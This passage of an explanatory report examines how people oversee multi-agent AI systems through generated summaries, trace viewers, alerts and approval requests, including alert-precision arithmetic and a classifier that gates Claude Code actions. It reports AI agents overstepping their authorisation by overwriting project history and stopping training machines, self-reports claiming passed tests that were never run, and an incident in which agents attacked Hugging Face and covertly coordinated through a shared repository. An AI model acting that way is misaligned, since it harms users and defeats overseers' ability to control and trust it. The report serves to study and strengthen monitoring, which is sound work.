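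Requiring a model to name the exact step where a run failed may be too strict. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that some runs have several plausible points of failure, and that GPT-5.1 often named a later step in the same chain of events. A reviewer can work backwards from that step. But even approximate answers were rare when *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) audited 143 of the TRAIL traces. GPT-4o, now an old model, came within two steps of the annotated error in 18% of traces and never named the exact step. Always choosing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the software traces.

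### How errors pass up the layers

A model in an upper layer usually receives only what the layer below has selected, and it can treat a mistake in that selection as fact. Barke and colleagues describe a cloud incident in which a database query failed because the agent couldn't reach the server. The rules AgentRx wrote mostly checked whether the agent had used the right query and the right cluster of machines, so its list of violations pointed to a mistake by the agent, and the final diagnosis missed the connection problem. In another run, a coordinating agent planned the rest of its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. A safety filter blocked the agent at step 51, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause rather than the earlier mistake.

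Errors in single judgments can also add up to a false statistic. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand whether the log supported 99 claims from self-reports, without seeing a model's earlier verdicts on those claims.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model credited 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader judged unsupported. If s is the share of claims that a human would accept, a model with these error rates would report a share of

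s × 29/36 + (1 − s) × 37/63.

The share of claims marked as supported is 81% if every claim is sound and 59% if none is. A summary based on this model would describe most claims as supported even if the agents had made them all up. More data would only make the figure look more precise, because the errors are biased in the agents' favour and don't cancel out.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts for this reason. They had balanced the sample across those verdicts, so the model's error rates over all claims may differ from those in the sample. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a larger one might be stricter. But Insights Generator also uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract facts from runs, and developers have good reason to use small models for a step they repeat thousands of times.

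Upper layers also can't report problems that lower layers never looked for. In Insights Generator, an investigator tests a hypothesis only if a scout has suggested it. If the scouts read 20 of 1,000 runs, their sample has only an 18% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. The orchestrator leaves refuted and inconclusive hypotheses out of the report, so when a problem isn't mentioned, a reader can't tell whether an agent tested for it.

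### Ways to check a summary

There are four fairly practical remedies, and they catch different mistakes.

| Remedy | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A link from each claim to a log entry | Invented or exaggerated claims | Whatever the summary omits |
| Random runs that a person reads | Common errors, including those that every model makes | Rare failures |
| Two independent summaries | Details that one model happened to overlook | Mistakes that both models make |
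| A list of what no model examined | Gaps in coverage | Misreadings of the rest |

Links take the least effort to use, because a person can compare a claim with one log entry in seconds. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it, and suggest marking claims that have no such action in the log. This would have exposed the agent that never ran its tests, but it would not expose the first self-report in the ten-action example, because "All tests pass" would link to step 8, a real test run without failures. The reader would have to look at step 7 to learn why there were no failures.

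A person who reads that run from the start will probably notice step 7. But hand-reading is slow (50 runs take about 18 hours at 22 minutes each), and a small sample shows little about rare failures. If none of the 50 has a serious problem, up to about 6% of the whole collection could still have one, at 95% confidence. The sample has to include runs that the model labeled harmless, since otherwise it can reveal the model's false alarms but not its misses. Hand-reading is most valuable for measuring the model's error rates, as in the check of 99 claims, because one such check can reveal a bias that affects the entire report.

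A second summary from another model is easy to obtain, and a reviewer needs to read only the points on which the two differ. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both models missed. If one model finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 12 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if both models tend to miss the same problems, so it is best to use models from different developers.

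The last remedy is to list what the model did not read or check, which takes almost no effort but is easy to forget. When GPT-5.4 read whole traces in the test by Madvil and colleagues, the researchers excluded the 23% of software traces that were too long for it and reported this in their table. An automatic summary might not mention such a gap, and its reader would assume that the model had read everything. Ordinary software should produce the list from its record of which files each model opened and which questions it answered about them, because a model that writes the list from memory can get it wrong.

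## Trace viewers and structured logs

A trace viewer keeps the record, unlike a summary, which may leave out the step that mattered. It changes the layout so that a reader can quickly see who did what, when, and at whose request. This reduces the part of cognitive load that comes from presentation. However, a viewer can only display what the software recorded during the run, so the software must log these details.

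### What the software has to record

Most trace viewers are built on spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The viewer uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree. When one agent gives work to another, it has to pass its identifiers with the request. Otherwise the second agent's spans have no parent, and the viewer shows their work as two unrelated runs.

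OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives spans and their fields common names, so that one viewer can read the records of many systems. It defines spans for creating or invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, adds that in systems with several agents, each agent needs its own name and an agent that hands over work must record the handover. An unnamed agent's steps appear in Honeycomb's timeline as "Unknown". Letting agents choose their own names is not enough, since two agents in the Hugging Face case both used PHASEONE.

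Parent identifiers record who requested a step but not what information the step used. *AgentTrails (2026)* notes that agent records rarely contain links to that information, and it tries to reconstruct them afterwards. In the earlier example of three agents and one settings file, every save could have the correct parent, and the tree would still not show that C had overwritten B's change.

The conventions are also unsettled, and OpenTelemetry labels them "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that earlier versions recorded every message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 changed this and renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name can miss older records.

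*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that even detailed logs may lack the evidence a reader needs, and that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. For instance, "success" might mean that a command ran, or that it achieved its purpose. The paper also distinguishes recorders built into the agents' software from recorders that intercept traffic at the software's boundaries. A built-in recorder can capture plans and reasoning, but it may miss messages that agents send through unplanned channels. A recorder at the shared repository would have been better placed to capture the improvised message board in the Hugging Face case.

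### One log in two forms

In this invented log, a coordinating agent and two workers calculate a total in euros.

```
09:00:00  total the March invoices in euros
09:00:02  get the exchange rate
09:00:02  add up the invoices
09:00:03  download started
09:00:03  download started
09:00:08  timeout, using saved copy
09:00:09  done
09:00:10  0.92
09:00:11  81,400 dollars
09:00:13  The March invoices come to 74,888 euros.
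```

One of the two downloads failed, but the log doesn't say which. If it was the invoices, the total may leave out recent ones. If it was the exchange rate, the total is wrong only by as much as the rate has moved. With an author, a parent and an end time for each step, a viewer can display the same run as a tree:

```
Agent or tool   Step                      Start     End       Result
coordinator     total the March invoices  09:00:00  09:00:13  74,888 euros
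  rates         get the exchange rate     09:00:02  09:00:10  0.92
    download    today's rate              09:00:03  09:00:08  timeout
    read file   saved copy of the rate    09:00:08  09:00:10  0.92
  invoices      add up the invoices       09:00:02  09:00:11  81,400 dollars
    download    March invoices            09:00:03  09:00:09  done
    calculate   sum of the amounts        09:00:09  09:00:11  81,400 dollars
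```

The reader can now see that the exchange rate is the doubtful figure. The rates agent replied with only "0.92", so the coordinator couldn't tell from the reply that the rate was old. The tree still doesn't show how old it was, so the reader has to open the saved file, if the recorder kept its contents.

### Displays and the questions they answer

| Display | Question | Answer in the invoice example |
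|---|---|---|
| Timeline | What happened when, and how long did it take? | Two downloads ran at once, and one failed after five seconds |
| Graph or tree | Who asked whom to do what? | The coordinator asked one agent for the rate and another for the sum |
| Search and filter | Where do steps of this kind occur? | A filter for errors finds the timeout |
| Detail on demand | What exactly happened in this step? | The saved file contains the date of the rate |
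| Comparison of runs | What was different this time? | An earlier run may have used a current rate |
| Annotation | What has a reviewer concluded about this step? | A note can mark the rate as out of date |

Most tools combine several of these displays. AgentGUI (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), developed at ETH Zürich, takes in live sessions from Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and experimentally from Claude agents. Its dashboard shows the agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Clicking a desk opens a feed of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, a technical log, the terminal output, and the files the agent wrote.

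A timeline of several agents can also reveal how information spread. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses logs from a simulated town with 25 agents. It draws each agent as a coloured line that runs through the places the agent visits, and marks conversations where lines meet. A second view traces possible causes of a decision, and a third replays the scene on a map. In one example, an agent that was writing a novel learned of a Valentine's Day party without talking to anyone. The lines showed it in the same room as two agents who were discussing the party, so it had overheard them. The tool infers causal links partly from how similar two events are, so a reader should treat them as suggestions.

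Filters are quick to use but can separate an error from its consequences. The viewer made by Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has buttons that filter for tool calls, errors, and steps that took more than five seconds. In the invoice example, the errors button would show the timeout, which did no harm by itself, and hide the next step, in which the agent used the old rate.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a viewer built for coding agents. One user had to sort out a similar problem when the viewer marked three errors in red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, and later searches worked normally. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it finished its research but never produced the web page he wanted. He learned the cause from the agent's summary at the last step.

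Showing detail on demand lets a reader start with a few lines and expand only the steps that look important. The reader also needs an easy way back to the original text. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis (2026)* describes a tool that produces several views of a log and keeps the same line numbers in each, so line 812 in a short view is also line 812 in the full one. The change of format helped a language model learn from earlier runs, but the experiments did not involve human readers.

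Collapsing steps can also hide a failure. If the reader collapses the invoice trace to three lines, they see only that the rates agent returned 0.92, and nothing looks wrong. A trace viewer can reduce this risk by showing a warning on the parent step whenever a step beneath it fails.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool built at Microsoft that lets users compare two versions of the same run. It shows the full messages of a live team of agents beside an overview with one small rectangle per message, coloured by type, sender or recipient. The user can return the team to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue. The new run appears in a column next to the old one. This lets the user explore what would have happened if the message had been different, which the definition of a decisive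 error requires. But as with any repeated run, one better outcome doesn't prove that the edit caused it. AGDebugger also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as an email that an agent has sent.

Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, compares whole collections of transcripts. If a user asks why a new version of an agent scores worse than the old one, Transluce says an analysis agent compares the scores, reads the failed transcripts, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a newer format for these investigations, in which database queries and a language model's readings are separate steps. The distinction is useful because a query gives the same count every time, while a reading depends on the model's judgment. Docent partly generates summaries, so its reports need the same checks as other generated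 summaries.

Annotrace, Huang and colleagues' annotation tool, reads six trace formats and turns each run into a nested list of steps. Reviewers write their own questions, such as "Was this step correct?", and can add follow-up questions that depend on the answer. A model can propose the questions and a first set of answers. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or the model, and the model's suggestions never overwrite a person's decision. It also calculates how often two annotators agree. Two models agreed on 91% of answers, in a sample of only 22.

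### Tests with users

Several of these tools have had at least a small user study. The table compares each tool with the simpler display its developers chose as a baseline.

| Tool | Participants and material | Time | Accuracy | Felt effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 people, runs of a single agent | 90 seconds per question, down from 145 | 93%, up from 80% | Lower |
| VibeTrace | 20 people, parts of coding sessions | 44 seconds per question, down from 100 | 95%, up from 76% | Not reported |
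| AgentLens | 14 people, 25 simulated agents | 20 seconds for one question about interactions, down from 92 | Higher overall | Not compared |
| AGDebugger | 6 people, runs of five agents | Not compared | Descriptions of errors equally good | Not reported |
| TraceView | 5 researchers, a software repair run | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Docent | No user study known | – | – | – |
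| Annotrace | No user study reported | – | – | – |

In one of the more careful tests, each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about a different run in the Hermes framework's own dashboard. The questions covered what the agent had done, how long it took, which files it wrote, what it did in the terminal, and what went wrong. AgentGUI helped most with finding the agent's output files, which was 74 seconds faster per question, and with working out how the agent had spent its time, which was 59 seconds faster.

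The p-value for the questions about time was 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, the smallest that the researchers' test can produce with eight people. This means that all eight participants were faster with AgentGUI. The gain in accuracy is less certain because one person scored only 50% with the ordinary dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

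VibeTrace had the largest gain in accuracy. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where an error was, or what caused it. They used VibeTrace's tree for five questions and the agent's plain terminal output for the other five. Wrong answers fell from 24% with the terminal output to 5% with the tree. In a separate study, eight experienced users rated VibeTrace's usability at 85.9 out of 100. Six of them spent most of their time in the tree, and the other two spent most of theirs in the ordinary dialogue.

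AgentLens is the only tool in the table whose test involved more than a handful of agents. The test compared it with a replay of the town with text logs. Participants took an average of 51 seconds to find the cause of one behaviour with AgentLens and 181 seconds with the replay. Over 42% of them failed to find it with the replay. Nine of the 14 used AgentLens to trace how a topic had spread through the town, which nearly all of them considered impossible with the replay. But participants rated AgentLens's usability at only 67.5 out of 100, and some said it required technical knowledge.

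The AGDebugger results are less encouraging. Six participants each looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked the overview and the reset function. They described the errors equally well with both, although five of the six preferred the full tool. They had 15 minutes per run and read for about ten before making an edit. Reading either log in full would have taken about half an hour, so probably nobody read a whole one closely. Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of them succeeded.

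So far, the only evidence in favour of TraceView (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is users' opinions. The five researchers who tried it mostly found its graph easier to scan than a raw log, but their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5.

All these studies come from the tools' developers, who also chose the comparison. More importantly, the largest gains in accuracy came when participants had a specific question to answer. Participants who are asked "What caused this error?" already know there was an error. In the Magentic-UI study, people had to decide for themselves whether an answer was right, and the improved interface did not help them catch more of the wrong ones. There is fairly good evidence that a viewer helps people find things in a trace, but much less that it helps them notice a failure they had no reason to suspect.

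### Failures that the display was not built for

A display designed around known failures can hide unknown ones. TraceView, for example, connects an agent's thoughts, actions and results with twelve fixed labels, including "repetition", "contradiction" and "misinterpretation". Users can filter by these labels to find unproductive parts of a run. But the labels only apply to links within a step or between neighbouring steps. If a result in step 40 contradicts one in step 4, the graph can't link them, and the run may look sound.

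Most of these tools still let developers open the raw record. In TraceView, for example, selecting a point in the graph opens the original text. This is an advantage over a summary without links. Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve developers who doubted agents' summaries and preferred displays based on recorded actions, which they could check.

The reply holds only if someone kept the raw record. *Redpanda's See What Your Agent Did* explains that an agent set to record only metadata keeps the outline of a conversation without its content. A company may choose this setting to protect customers' data, but reviewers then can't read what the agent's messages said. Even when the record is complete, a reviewer needs a reason to open it. Someone with thirty more runs to review will probably move on if the graph is tidy and shows no warnings.

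The main display is better organised by plain facts, such as time, place and author, with failure categories as optional filters. AgentLens works roughly this way, and some study participants used it to find behaviour that nobody had told them to look for. One noticed that an agent had not left its room all day because its plan didn't require it to. Another found an agent that could observe its neighbour through a wall. With the replay, participants had thought all the agents' behaviour looked logical.

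Annotrace also avoids fixed categories by letting reviewers write their own. But the model that proposes questions reads only ten randomly chosen runs, so a reviewer who simply accepts its questions may never look for rarer failures.

### As the number of agents grows

A screen 1,080 pixels high fits 60 rows of readable text at 18 pixels each, so a timeline with one row per agent would need 20 screens to show the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case. A reader scrolling through them has to remember what was on earlier screens, which is the kind of load the display was supposed to remove.

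Lines between agents become unreadable sooner. If n agents change places at random in a display like the one in AgentLens, their lines cross an average of n(n − 1)/4 times. That is 150 crossings for 25 agents and about 360,000 for 1,200. Real agents don't move at random, and a good layout prevents many crossings. But Lu and colleagues found some hard to avoid, and they expect more as the number of agents and hours increases.

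A viewer can group the agents instead. Forty groups of 30 fit on one screen, but to find one agent's bad decision, a reader has to open the right group. Search works with any number of agents if the reader knows what to search for. Even then, the Hugging Face investigators would not have learned from a search for PHASEONE that it was an agent's name.

Nobody has established how many agents a display can show before it stops helping. AgentGUI is meant for fleets of agents, but participants in its study examined one run at a time, and the largest test in the table had 25 agents in a town where most events were harmless. Somewhere beyond a few dozen agents, a reader can no longer follow all of them on the screen. A trace viewer is then mainly useful for inspecting what a search, a random sample or an analysis agent has already picked out, as in the Hugging Face case.

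## Alerts, approval requests and false alarms

A trace viewer helps a person who already knows which run to open. When agents complete thousands of runs a day, companies mostly use alerts to pick out the few worth reading. Software checks every record and notifies a person when it finds something suspicious, so people read when alerted instead of continuously. This can save a lot of reading, but only if enough alerts point to real problems and the people who receive them still act on them.

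### From a signal to a response

Alerting has six stages, and a mistake at any one can make the others useless. The table applies these stages to the invented trace in which agent A counted 309 duplicates in the orders table and deleted 312 rows.

| Stage | What happens | In the orders example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Software measures something about a step or a run | It compares the rows deleted with the duplicates counted |
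| Threshold | Software raises an alert if the measurement is high enough | Any difference counts |
| Grouping | Software merges alerts that seem to have one cause | Ten agents that read the same faulty ledger produce one alert |
| Priority | Software ranks the alert by urgency | A deletion without a backup ranks high |
| Routing | Software chooses who receives it | The owner of the orders table gets it |
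| Response | A person investigates and acts | The owner pauses A and restores three rows |

A signal can come from a fixed rule, such as this comparison of two numbers, or from a model that evaluates the agents' reasoning. A rule takes little compute and is predictable, but somebody has to think of it first. A model can detect problems that nobody listed, though its errors are harder to predict.

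Grouping alerts matters more when agents interact. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a system without grouping could have sent 700 alerts about one event. But grouping can also hide the most serious action. If 200 deletions share one alert and only one of them removed customer data, a person who opens two or three will probably miss it and close the whole group.

Agent A's deletion took a second, so an alert triggered by the deletion would have come too late to prevent it. An approval request avoids this by pausing the agent until a person answers.

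### How many alerts are real

The precision of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Suppose that a share p of runs are bad, and that a monitor flags a share d of the bad runs (its detection rate) and a share f of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of N runs, it correctly flags N × p × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f. N cancels out, which leaves Bayes' rule for the probability that a flagged run is bad:

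precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that agents complete 100,000 runs a day, ten of which are bad, and that the monitor detects 95% of bad runs. For the table, suppose also that a person needs 5 minutes to check an alert.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
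| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 1,009 alerts a day. Checking them would occupy ten or eleven people full time, and they would find one bad run for every 106 alerts. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all ten bad runs, only 1% of its alerts would point to one.

Here, 99% of alerts are false even though the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, is 1%. Readers can easily mistake that 1% for the share of alerts that are false, partly because hospitals and security teams often use "false alarm rate" in that sense.

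The same rule in terms of odds shows how good a monitor has to be:

odds that an alert is real = odds that a run is bad × d/f

The odds that a run is bad are about 1 to 10,000. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the monitor must be about 10,000 times as likely to flag a bad run as a good one. In 1999, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack entry and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries, a third of its alerts would be false.

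Precision also depends on how often the agents' runs go bad. If the agents improve until only one run in 100,000 is bad, the precision in the last row of the table falls from 49% to 9%, although the monitor is as good as before. On a day when 700 runs go wrong together, even the monitor in the first row has a precision of 40%. Its alerts are most reliable when many runs go wrong, but its users may have learned to ignore them by then.

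These figures count only what the monitor flags. Observers searching pictures for rare tools missed 30% of them. If the people checking the 1,009 alerts missed the same share of the real ones, they would spend 84 hours and catch fewer than seven of the ten bad runs.

### The trade against missed cases

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but then the monitor misses more bad runs. Suppose that the monitor gives each run a score, and that the scores of good and bad runs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If a threshold that flags 1% of good runs catches 95% of bad ones, other thresholds give these results:

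| Good runs flagged | Bad runs caught, of 10 | Alerts a day | Precision | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 10,009 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 108 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 16 | 37% | 1.3 hours |

A company needs a better monitor to cut false alarms to 0.01% and still catch 95% of the bad runs. Moving this monitor's threshold from 1% to 0.1% saves 75 hours of checking a day but misses 1.4 more bad runs. That is worthwhile if a bad run usually spoils a draft, but far too dangerous if it deletes customer data, so it makes sense to set different thresholds for different actions.

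Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a measured example of this trade-off. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) decides whether Claude Code may take an action. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material with written reasoning.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
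|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user authorised. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from 1% to 17%. For every 100,000 actions, it would prevent about 8,100 false blocks but let ten more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

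In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to the code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Giving the classifier more information might reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas changing its threshold cannot reduce both. Anthropic has since begun telling the classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before it evaluates a command that could discard that work.

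### Control rooms, hospitals and security teams

Operators of chemical plants and refineries ran into these problems decades ago. Early control rooms had limited space on their alarm panels, and every new alarm required wiring, so engineers often had to give up an old alarm to add one. When computers replaced the panels in the 1980s, adding an alarm became as easy as adding a rule to an agent monitor is now. Installers set alarms at 20% and 80% of a sensor's range out of habit, and plants added another alarm after almost every operating mistake.

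In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of disturbances in the plant. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms' priority rankings did not help them much, because engineers had given 87% of the alarms high priority.

Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood. Two guidelines set benchmarks for how many alarms one operator should receive. A British association of equipment users first published EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009.

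| Measure | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | One alarm in 10 minutes is acceptable, one in 5 is manageable, one in 2 is probably too many | About 150 a day are acceptable, and about 300 are the most an operator can manage |
| Bursts | Up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes of a disturbance are manageable, and more than 100 are excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time |
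| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The monitor with 1,009 alerts a day raises one about every 86 seconds, well above these limits for a single operator. The limits may be too high for agent alerts, which can take longer to check. At 5 minutes each, checking 300 alerts a day would take 25 hours. The limits are rules of thumb from engineering practice, and a low count doesn't show that the remaining alarms are useful.

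ISA-18.2 also restricts alarms to conditions that require a timely response from the operator, and engineers must record each alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the correct response. Unless somebody needs to act on it, a notice that an agent has taken longer than usual would not qualify as an alarm and could go into a log instead.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows why the relevance of alarms matters as well as their number. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms eventually fell more than two hours behind.

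The operators also misread a panel light that went out when the control system sent the relief valve a command to close. They thought it meant the valve had closed, and they did not shut a backup valve until two hours and 22 minutes into the accident. An alert based on an agent's self-report has the same weakness, because it may show that the agent issued a command but not whether the command worked.

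Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms they checked, 88.8% were false. Nurses who hear so many alarms can develop alarm fatigue, responding more slowly or not at all. Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal.

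Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had faced more such alarms in the previous two hours. They may also have been busier at those times, so the false alarms may not have caused the delay.

Removing alarms can work. At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the heart-rate limits on one ward's monitors and removed a class of warnings that stopped by themselves. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the hospital reported no harm from missed alarms.

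Corporate security analysts read alerts about possible intrusions. A 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra, which sells detection software, reported that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra has a commercial interest in high figures, and these rest on what analysts recalled. The problem is still real. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected the malware that thieves were using to steal 40 million card numbers, but staff who looked at the alerts decided that they needed no immediate follow-up.

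Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) found that many of the alerts security analysts call false correctly detect what the rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator doing maintenance. Agent alerts will often be like this, and including the user's original request in the alert would let a reviewer settle many of these cases in seconds.

### Warnings that draw attention away

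Even accurate alerts affect what people look at. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), participants supervised simulated robots that followed winding paths across a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. Unless the participant redirected it first, the robot either corrected itself or stopped completely six seconds later. Participants scored points for every second a robot stayed on its path.

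Each participant supervised three robots and six robots, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes each time. The warnings were orange icons in a list beside the map. Without them, participants had to notice the drift on the map. The results cover 21 participants, mostly students, and exclude one other person who preferred to watch the robots without helping them.

With six robots, warnings made people about 2.1 seconds faster at redirecting a drifting robot, and the median number of complete stops fell from two to zero. With three robots, warnings made people about one second faster. People with warnings reacted about as quickly with six robots as with three, so the warnings seem to have removed much of the delay caused by supervising more robots.

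More than half of the participants stopped using the map to monitor the robots and used it mainly to steer them. One said it was "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another went straight to each warning, then back to the list for the next, and lost sight of the other robots. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that people fixated on the alerts and lost their overview, which could harm their situation awareness.

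This conclusion is based on interviews, since the researchers did not test what people knew about the rest of the map. In the experiment, every drifting robot also got a warning and no other robot did, so it made sense to watch the list. Relying on the list would become dangerous if the warnings missed some failures. A supervisor who only opens flagged runs would never see the bad run that the monitor in the earlier example misses every two days on average, and would have little sense of what a normal run looks like.

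Some participants suggested showing the warnings on the map. The equivalent for agents is an alert that opens the trace at the suspicious step and shows the steps around it. Reading a few unflagged runs each day would also keep reviewers familiar with what normal runs look like.

Bahodi and colleagues also cite several studies in which false alarms reduced people's trust in a system. In one, drivers became less confident in a skid warning when it often came early, perhaps because they saw no danger yet. An agent monitor that flags a plan before the agent has done anything wrong could lose people's trust in the same way, even though early warnings leave the most time to act.

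### Approval requests

Coding agents usually ask before they run a command or change a file. The user is supposed to read the command and decide, but most commands are harmless, so approval requests have very low precision. They also stop the work, which gives users a reason to answer quickly.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if that share were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is more informative: the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject more of them simply because they have more opinions about a plan than about a command.

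To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The table is calculated from the published totals.

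| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked only six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, but it could also arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

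The testers worked in a study environment where a destructive command could not hurt them, and developers probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic, which designed the study, also sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

Many users were already avoiding the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 62% had at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests off.

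Anthropic responded by letting the classifier handle most approval requests. It previewed auto mode on 24 March 2026 and released it to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. Claude can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. The classifier judges riskier actions, and when it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

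This reserves the user's attention for cases more likely to matter. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and delete machines that were still training models. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

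The change also means that nobody reviews the dangerous actions that the classifier allows, and that users who rarely get approval requests know less about what the agent is doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do this well if requests are rare and explain what each command will change.

### Earlier alerts in the Hugging Face case

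An alert on 19 July 2026 led OpenAI to discover that its agents had begun attacking Hugging Face eight days earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring, which OpenAI expanded after the attack, examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour.

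The claim is plausible because the agents had reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and started their message board that afternoon, about two and a half days before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI gives no test results or false-alarm rate for the monitor. These agents had instructions to break into programs, so a monitor for hacking could easily have raised many alerts about agents doing what OpenAI had asked. We can't tell how much notice staff would have taken of this page without knowing how many others they would have received that week.

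OpenAI's staff had received earlier alerts. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network for open connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared software repository as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

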